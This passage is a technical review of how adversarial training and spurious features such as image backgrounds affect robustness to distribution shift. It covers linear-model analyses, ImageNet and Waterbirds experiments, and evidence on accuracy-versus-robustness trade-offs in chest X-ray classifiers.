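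These two sets of weights are not the best possible, but better ones wouldn't make the core feature the better choice. If the core feature has a variance of 1, a model that uses only that feature has a loss of at least 0.32 under an ℓ2 attack, which it reaches by shrinking its weight to about 0.93.

The divided model does badly when the spurious feature no longer has any relation to the core feature. If the spurious feature keeps its variance and the core feature's variance is again 1, the divided model's squared error without any attack rises to about 0.34, while the core model's is still 0.01.

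Moayeri and colleagues calculated the best weights for a similar model with two core features and three spurious ones. The spurious features' share of the total squared weight grew with the budget for ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ1 attacks with a large budget, the share levelled off at the proportion of features that are spurious, because these attacks penalise only the largest weight, which favours equal weights. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model did not use the spurious features until Moayeri and colleagues scaled them up. When they simulated a shift that broke the spurious correlations, a model trained on all the features was consistently more vulnerable than one trained only on the core features.

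The analysis assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which fits backgrounds better than the colour of the object itself. It also concerns the loss over the whole distribution rather than a finite training set. Unlike in Khani and Liang's regression, the extra weight on the spurious features therefore doesn't come from having too few examples.

### Twenty adversarially trained networks

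To see whether image networks behave the same way, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 ResNet18 and ResNet50 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Half were trained against ℓ2 attacks, with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and half against ℓ∞ attacks, with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The table shows how many relied on backgrounds more than the standard network did. The background gap is again the accuracy lost when an object appears on a random background instead of one from its own category, and the Waterbirds gap is the accuracy lost when the background doesn't match the bird.

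| Test | ℓ2-trained networks with a larger gap | ℓ∞-trained networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 background gap | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds gap | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The increase can be large. On ImageNet-9, the standard ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were switched to random ones, while the ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9%. On both datasets, the gaps generally grew with the budget. The difference between the norms also fits the linear model, in which ℓ2 training always favours spreading the weight, but ℓ∞ training does so only if the spurious features have a large enough scale.

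However, adversarial training also makes networks less accurate overall. The ResNet50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 scored 56.1% on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 75.8% for the standard one. In *Noise or Signal*, the least accurate network also had a larger background gap than the most accurate one. Lower accuracy may therefore explain part of the increase. Comparing each adversarially trained network with a standard network of the same accuracy would help separate the two effects.

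For the Waterbirds test, Moayeri and colleagues froze each network's features and trained a new last layer on the usual biased training set. The gap therefore reflects how a layer trained on biased data uses those features, and a layer trained on balanced images might give the background less weight.

A third test compared two kinds of distribution shift. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage. The damage affects both object and background and leaves their correlation in place. ObjectNet contains photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Dividing each network's accuracy on these sets by its ImageNet accuracy partly corrects for the general loss of accuracy. This ratio was roughly constant across the networks for ImageNet-C, but for ObjectNet it was lower in the adversarially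 trained networks.

Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training does extra harm only when a distribution shift breaks spurious correlations. The contrast supports this, but their claim that ObjectNet changes only spurious features is doubtful. A chair on its side shows a different outline from an upright one, so some of the drop in accuracy could come from core features that look unfamiliar.

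Moayeri and colleagues also added noise to one region of a picture at a time. As the ℓ2 training budget rose, networks became less sensitive to noise on the object relative to noise elsewhere. For ℓ∞ training, this happened on RIVAL10, which has ten broad classes, but not on Salient ImageNet, which has 1,000. They suggest that scale explains the difference, because with 1,000 classes, some other class will have a very similar background, so a smaller perturbation is enough to make the background indicate the wrong class.

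The results for ℓ2 training also held for other architectures. A wider ResNet50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than its standard counterpart. But some wide networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks had smaller gaps than the standard one. This may be partly because they are less accurate, and so have less accuracy to lose. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can explain why ℓ∞ training would ignore a spurious feature, but not why it would reduce reliance below the level of standard training.

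### A colour cue that raises accuracy under attack

The linear model also suggests that a spurious feature could make a network harder to attack. To test this, Moayeri and colleagues tinted the images of CIFAR-10, making most images from the first five classes redder and most from the other five greener, and giving the rest the opposite tint. They then trained ResNet18 networks in the standard way on versions of the dataset with different proportions of the two tints in each class, and attacked them on test images tinted in the same proportions.

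Accuracy under attack rose with the correlation between tint and class. Accuracy on unattacked images also rose, but by less. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on unattacked images. Making images brighter or darker instead of tinting them had a similar effect.

This is because the tint was large, raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning a red tint into a green one means changing two channels by 0.25 each, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. An attacker within that budget can damage the fine detail that separates a cat from a dog but can't remove the evidence the tint gives about which half of the classes the picture belongs to.

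This is close to the proposed experiment with blue and green backgrounds. The result counts against the general claim that spurious correlations cause vulnerability, but not against the narrower claim that faint spurious features do. Moayeri and colleagues accept that the features that help in their experiment may differ from those other researchers blame for vulnerability.

The tint is artificial, so they ran a similar test with backgrounds. They trained networks further on ImageNet-9 pictures whose backgrounds came either from the object's own category or from a random one, then attacked each network on the same kind of picture. Informative backgrounds raised accuracy for every network, and nearly always raised it more under attack. In both experiments the correlation still held in the test images, so the gains might disappear if it no longer did.

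### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identify conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on a spurious feature. These conditions may explain the smaller gaps of some ℓ∞-trained networks.

In their model, the label is $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is normally distributed around $\mu_1$ times the label. The spurious feature is distributed around $\mu_2$ times the label in a share $\zeta$ of the examples, and around the opposite value in the rest. The separability of a feature, written $m$, measures how far apart its two clusters are relative to their spread:

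$$m_n = \mu_n^{\top}\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n,$$

where $\Sigma_n$ is the feature's covariance. For a single number with variance 1, this is just $\mu_n^2$. A classifier that uses only the core feature is then right 84% of the time when $\mu_1 = 1$ and 98% of the time when $\mu_1 = 2$.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change whenever the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with two stages:

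1. Fit a linear classifier to the clean training data.
2. Shift every training example by the perturbation that most reduces this classifier's margin, and fit a second classifier to the shifted data.

They then test both classifiers on clean data in which the spurious feature matches the label half the time. If the second classifier is more accurate on this data, the perturbations have improved robustness to the broken correlation.

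Adversarial training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations can lower accuracy on the balanced data when the bias is strong and the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core feature. Training with ℓ∞ perturbations can raise that accuracy when the bias is moderate, or when the bias is strong but the core feature is easier to separate. Training with ℓ2 perturbations gave no consistent gain.

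A simpler classifier than theirs, which weights each feature by the average of the feature times the label, helps to explain the pattern. This average is $\mu_1$ for the core feature and $(2\zeta - 1)\mu_2$ for the spurious one. An ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts the same amount $\epsilon$ from both, so the smaller average loses a larger share of its value. The table shows the effect for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

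| Case | $\zeta$ | $\mu_1$ | $\mu_2$ | Spurious weight ÷ core weight, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate bias | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Strong bias, core feature easier | 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Strong bias, spurious feature easier | 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.89 |

The perturbation therefore strengthens whichever feature was already dominant. An ℓ2 perturbation, by contrast, subtracts amounts proportional to the two weights, so it leaves their ratio unchanged in this simple classifier.

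Wang and colleagues confirmed their calculations on synthetic data with two features. Ordinary adversarial training, with new perturbations at every step, produced the same pattern, so the two-stage model seems a reasonable substitute for it in this setting. They did not test images, because nobody has a good way to measure or adjust the separability of features in real photographs.

Their results are compatible with those of Moayeri and colleagues, who also found that ℓ∞ attacks favour the spurious feature only under certain conditions. But it isn't clear that separability is the right name for the condition. Wang and colleagues set the variance to 1 in their theoretical comparisons and varied the means. Moving the means apart makes a feature easier to separate, but it also makes the feature larger relative to the attack budget, which is close to what Moayeri and colleagues call scale. Varying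 the means and the variance independently would show which matters.

The analysis may explain why some ℓ∞-trained networks have smaller background gaps on photographs. If those networks already relied mainly on the object, ℓ∞ training could have strengthened that reliance. Testing this would require estimating how easily each network can separate objects and backgrounds.

### Inverse adversarial training

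Some newer forms of adversarial training may increase the reliance on backgrounds further. UIAT, a method that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses inverse adversarial examples, which are images with a small perturbation that *lowers* the network's loss and raises its confidence in the right answer. The method trains the network to give an attacked image of a gull the same output as an inverse adversarial example of a gull.

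Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, compared heatmaps of the image regions that a UIAT-trained network and an ordinary adversarially trained network relied on. As they strengthened the inverse perturbation, the UIAT network's heatmaps overlapped more with the background than the other network's did, but their overlap with the foreground was no greater. They infer that the UIAT network's extra confidence comes largely from background features.

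The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues define the foreground as regions with high class activation and the background as regions with low activation. By that definition, a gull's feet count as background if their activation is low. The comparison is also between two kinds of adversarial training, and doesn't include a network with standard training.

Their repair, DHAT, changes the training target. It blanks out the foreground of the inverse example and computes the network's class scores for the remaining background, $\check z_B$. It subtracts these from the scores for the whole inverse example, $\check z$, and trains the network to produce the resulting scores on attacked images.

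In June 2026, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, argued that this removes too much. They took 50 images from each ImageNet class, deleted the backgrounds using masks from a segmentation model, and measured the change in accuracy. Some classes lost a lot of accuracy, while others lost little or even gained. The background helps to identify a snowplough, for example, but can mislead a network about a sewing machine. Their method, HICAT, therefore subtracts a variable share of the background scores:

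$$\check z^{*} = \check z - w(x)\,\check z_B, \qquad w(x) = \frac{1 - g(x)}{2}.$$

Here $g(x)$ is an estimate between −1 (the background is harmful) and +1 (it is helpful), so $w(x)$ runs from 1 to 0. The table compares the three methods on the same architecture, with accuracy in percent. The attack budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, AutoAttack |
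|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.9 | 52.2 | 62.6 | 40.2 |
| DHAT | 84.0 | 53.1 | 65.9 | 41.7 |
| HICAT | 85.9 | 54.6 | 67.1 | 42.9 |

Part of HICAT's gain comes from adjusting the share $w(x)$. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.0% with $w(x)$ fixed at one half for every image, 53.7% with one value per class, and 54.6% (the figure in the table) with one value per image. More accurate masks raised it further, to 56.1%.

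It is doubtful, however, that $g(x)$ separates useful context from spurious features. To train the estimator, Luo and colleagues compare a separate network's confidence in the correct class on the whole image with its confidence when noise replaces the object. The resulting score is close to +1 whenever confidence is higher on the whole image, and close to −1 whenever it is higher on the background alone. If the network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.99 for a gull on a lake and 0.90 for the lake alone, the score is close to +1, and HICAT keeps almost all of the lake's contribution, even though the lake is a cue that could fail elsewhere.

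The accuracy figures can't settle this either, because backgrounds in the CIFAR and ImageNet test sets are correlated with the objects much as they are in training. A test with swapped backgrounds, such as ImageNet-9, would be more informative. HICAT also beat UIAT by 2.39 points under AutoAttack on MNIST, whose handwritten digits have no scenery behind them, so at least some of its advantage probably comes from something other than how it handles backgrounds.

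Luo and colleagues report results for MART (an older form of adversarial training), UIAT, DHAT and HICAT on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On all three datasets, the differences in AutoAttack accuracy between successive methods are exactly 1.50, 0.93 and 1.46 points. Separate experiments would rarely agree to the hundredth of a point, so other researchers should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

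## How often accuracy and robustness conflict on real image data

If more accurate networks were usually also more robust, developers could expect to improve robustness by training for accuracy. The two goals conflict on Waterbirds, where methods that protect the worst group lower average accuracy by a few points. But Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to make the background misleading. On many test sets that researchers collected for other purposes, networks that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on new data.

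### Accuracy on the line

The main evidence comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, who compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. For each pair of datasets they followed the same steps:

1. Train many models on the original data, varying the architecture, the settings, the number of images and the length of training.
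2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from the original source and on images from a new source.
3. Plot each model as a point, with its original accuracy on the horizontal axis and its new accuracy on the vertical axis.

Both axes use the probit scale, which stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%. It replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point on a standard bell curve with a share $a$ of the area to its left. An increase from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, covers the same distance on this scale as an increase from 50% to about 61%. The points follow a straight line much more closely on this scale than on an ordinary one.

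The slope of the line shows how much of a gain on the original data carries over to the new data. If the slope is negative, models that do better on the original data do worse on the new data. The scatter around the line shows how well original accuracy predicts new accuracy, and is usually measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Original data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
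|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the original collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also a repeat | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras at new locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras at new locations | 63 | 0.536 |

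On CIFAR-10, longer training or more images from the same source moved a model along the line relating accuracy on the two test sets, but not off it. Networks trained only on ImageNet formed a different line, with a smaller drop in accuracy between the test sets.

A rising line means that the ranking of the models stays roughly the same, though every model may do worse on the new data.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such lines can arise. The images of two classes form two clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. In the new data, the centres of the clouds are $\alpha$ times as far from the midpoint, the spread is $\gamma$ times as large, and the centres also shift in a random direction. For a linear classifier and large $d$,

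$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}).$$

With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a classifier that scores 80% on the original data scores about 72% on the new data, and one that scores 95% scores about 88%. The random shift has little effect because, in many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction the classifier uses.

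When a spurious correlation breaks, as when waterbirds start to appear on land, the data change along the direction that biased training taught the network to use, so the shift is not random. Miller and colleagues accept that the relation between accuracy before and after a shift can be highly non-linear if an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the shift. Their model therefore explains the linear relation only for changes unrelated to what the networks have learned. It does not cover broken spurious correlations, the case on which the three positions differ.

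### Inverse relations

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, the clearest being Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals, where differences in staining and imaging account for much of the shift. Models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new one. Strong data augmentation reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined the same dataset more closely. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their original training, froze the features, and retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data. Across the retrained versions of nearly every network, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the original hospitals rose.

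The differences in original accuracy were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. These covered a wider range of accuracies and showed clearly that new accuracy first rose with original accuracy and then fell. Because the penalty is designed to produce unusual classifiers, this experiment shows that a trade-off is possible with these features, but not that a developer would normally encounter one.

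Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of the models they compared. When Teney's team plotted all ten networks together, using only the layers trained for ten passes, the falling lines disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar accuracy on the original data but very different accuracy on the new data. They make the same criticism of Lynch and colleagues, who reported no correlation on Spawrious after tuning every method to 98% or 99% accuracy on the original data. With so little variation in original accuracy, a trend in either direction would be hard to see.

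Accuracy on the original distribution and accuracy on the new one were inversely related, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds and one text dataset. Within a training run, the model with the highest original accuracy often did not have the highest new accuracy. In those cases, using original accuracy to decide when to stop training would discard the more robust model.

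These results don't show that accuracy and robustness always conflict. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods on Camelyon17, which use extra knowledge about the task, beat all their models on both measures. They also say that how often the two are inversely related is hard to estimate.

A negative correlation between accuracy and robustness doesn't prove that there is a spurious feature. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to produce one.

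### What a valid benchmark must contain

Rising lines are weak evidence of robustness if the new test sets leave the spurious correlations intact. In the earlier worked example, the model that followed the spurious feature still beat the core model after the feature's agreement with the label fell from 90% to 85%. A plot of those two models would slope upwards, even though the more accurate one ignores the core feature. The slope turns negative only when the agreement falls below 80%.

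*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument in general form. It derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. A related abstract, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition. The correlation between the spurious features and the label must either reverse in the new data or become weak enough relative to the noise.

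Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets for testing models on new data and found that, on most of them, models with higher accuracy on the original data also tend to have higher accuracy on the new data. They list only a few of the datasets as well-specified tests of robustness to spurious features. To find better ones, they suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that naturally change a correlation.

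Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that carefully tuned standard training matched the best specialised methods on seven datasets. One possible explanation is that using spurious features barely lowers test accuracy on these datasets, so removing those features would improve it little.

The critique does not show that conflicts are common in practice. A test set of satellite images from later years may be a poor test of reliance on spurious features but a fair sample of the images a satellite-image classifier will be used on. If so, the rising line is useful to that classifier's developer. But nobody chose these benchmarks to represent real uses, so we can't determine how often accuracy and robustness conflict by counting how many benchmarks show the line.

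### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

Medical imaging is the best-studied case in which a spurious feature stops predicting the label. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems but only 0.815 at a third. Ranking the original X-rays by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

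Ye and colleagues describe pneumonia classifiers that relied on metal tokens visible in X-rays, which identify the hospital but have nothing to do with disease. The tokens help predict who is ill as long as the mix of hospitals stays the same, but they don't help at a new hospital.

COVID-19 classifiers had a similar weakness. In early datasets, the X-rays of infected patients often came from one source and those of other patients from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported in 2021 that networks trained on such data relied on confounding cues instead of signs of the disease. The networks looked accurate in ordinary tests but failed at new hospitals. In the breast MRI experiment by Won and colleagues, the confounding cue was the type of scanner.

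However, a change in accuracy at a new hospital is not always due to a shortcut. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) shows early results, given as AUCs, for a network trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and tested on PadChest, a dataset from Spain.

| Finding | NIH | PadChest | Change |
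|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.73 | 0.83 | +0.10 |
| Consolidation | 0.82 | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| Mass | 0.88 | 0.89 | +0.01 |
| Nodule | 0.81 | 0.74 | −0.07 |
| Infiltration | 0.73 | 0.60 | −0.13 |

The network did better in Spain on three of the five findings, including pneumonia. The Spanish cases may have been clearer, or the same label may have meant different things in the two datasets. Cohen and colleagues mention disagreement about the labels. A network that has learned one hospital's use of "infiltration" will look worse at a hospital that uses the word differently, even if it relies only on the lungs.

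### Demographic shortcuts

A network can also infer a patient's age, sex or race from an X-ray and use it as evidence about the disease. Developers can measure the harm as a fairness gap (the difference in error rates between groups) and train the network to close it.

In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested whether correcting for demographic shortcuts in medical imaging networks still works in new settings. They confirmed that the networks use these shortcuts, and found that correcting for them worked well on data like the training data. But the models that best balanced accuracy and fairness on that data did not keep their advantage in new settings. Models whose features contained less demographic information were often the fairest at new sites.

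That finding gives some support to removing spurious features rather than reweighting them, but it comes from comparing trained models, so something else about those models might explain their fairness. Removal also has a drawback when a disease really is more common in one group. Zhao and Gordon's bound shows that any network whose predictions are independent of group membership must then make some errors.

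*CIV-DG* (2026) tests accuracy and fairness together at unseen sites. It leaves out one chest X-ray source at a time, trains on the others, and reports the AUC and two measures of the gap between demographic groups at the source left out. Unlike a test at the original hospital, this design can show whether a correction transfers to a new site.

### A conflict hidden in the average

Even when models are tested at a new hospital, a single overall accuracy figure can hide a conflict between accuracy and robustness. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect whether a chest X-ray has an abnormal finding. The training data came from four sources and the new data from a fifth. Across all 71,433 new X-rays, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on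 the original data. On a subset of 55,000 (77%), the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the original data tended to be less accurate on the subset.

Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches for such subsets. Let $s_j$ be 1 if the subset includes image $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the chosen size. The algorithm looks for

$$\min_{s}\; \text{corr}\big(\text{original accuracy},\; \text{accuracy on the images with } s_j = 1\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_j = S.$$

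Trying every subset is impossible, so the method lets each $s_j$ take values between 0 and 1 and improves them step by step. The table shows the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 on five image datasets. VLCS combines four collections of object photographs, and Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures of wildlife.

| Dataset | New images | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
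| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Salaudeen and colleagues chose their subsets using one set of models and measured the correlation on other models, because a search through tens of thousands of images will always find some on which the weaker models happen to do better. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not just collections of hard or mislabelled pictures.

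Some of the subsets also make sense to humans. On Terra Incognita, the selected images include partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded ones tend to show a bobcat in daylight at the centre of the frame. Among the X-rays, models that performed better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (disease of the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest).

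But a correlation doesn't measure how large the harm is. Suppose a better model loses one point of accuracy on 77% of the X-rays and gains ten points on the rest. Its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points, even though the correlation on the larger group could still be strongly negative. A developer might reasonably accept this tradeoff, or reject it if the patients in the larger group were sicker. The cause of the correlation is also uncertain. Models that fit the original hospitals' labelling habits more closely would do worse wherever the new hospital labels differently, and the search would pick out those images too.

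The models were conventional classifiers, such as ResNets and vision transformers, so the results don't show whether large vision-language models have the same hidden conflicts.

### Measuring the conflict fairly

Since the test data can create or hide a conflict, a fair measurement has to state which correlation changed and by how much. For example, new test data for a collapsed-lung classifier should include untreated patients, who have no chest drain. It is even better to vary the strength of the correlation, as Eastwood and colleagues did on Colored MNIST, and report accuracy at each level. The results show at what point the spurious feature stops being useful.

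The choice of training environments can also make the same method look fragile or robust. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) shows this on Colored MNIST. Standard methods did very badly on the test when the relationship between colour and label was the reverse of that in the training environments. Accuracy became much more even across environments when the training data also included an environment with the reversed relationship.

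The models should cover a wide range of original accuracy, which researchers can get by saving checkpoints throughout training. Each training run should be plotted separately, since differences between runs can hide the trend within each one. The models should also include networks trained in other ways, such as the adversarially trained networks that Moayeri and colleagues tested, which lost relatively more accuracy on ObjectNet than standard ones.

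*CIV-DG* selects its models using only data from the original sites, so no information about the new site leaks into the choice. This gives a fair estimate of what a developer without data from the new site could achieve. But selecting for accuracy on the original data also discards models with lower accuracy there and greater robustness, as Teney and colleagues point out. A study of the trade-off should therefore report both the selected model and the full plot.

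Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the benchmark audit, warns against averaging results across datasets. The same caution applies to averaging across groups within a dataset. Researchers should report accuracy for each group at the original and new sites, with the number of images in each, so that readers can see the size and direction of any loss.

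Even then, the groups may be the wrong ones. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that for any division of the data into groups, there is at least one group whose omission leads to one of two problems for group DRO. Either standard training does as well by group DRO's own measure, or some solution that is optimal by that measure does worse on the omitted group than standard training does. They therefore evaluate methods on groups withheld during tuning. If a method improves the worst known group but harms a withheld one, it has shifted errors to patients whom the usual worst-group score would not count.
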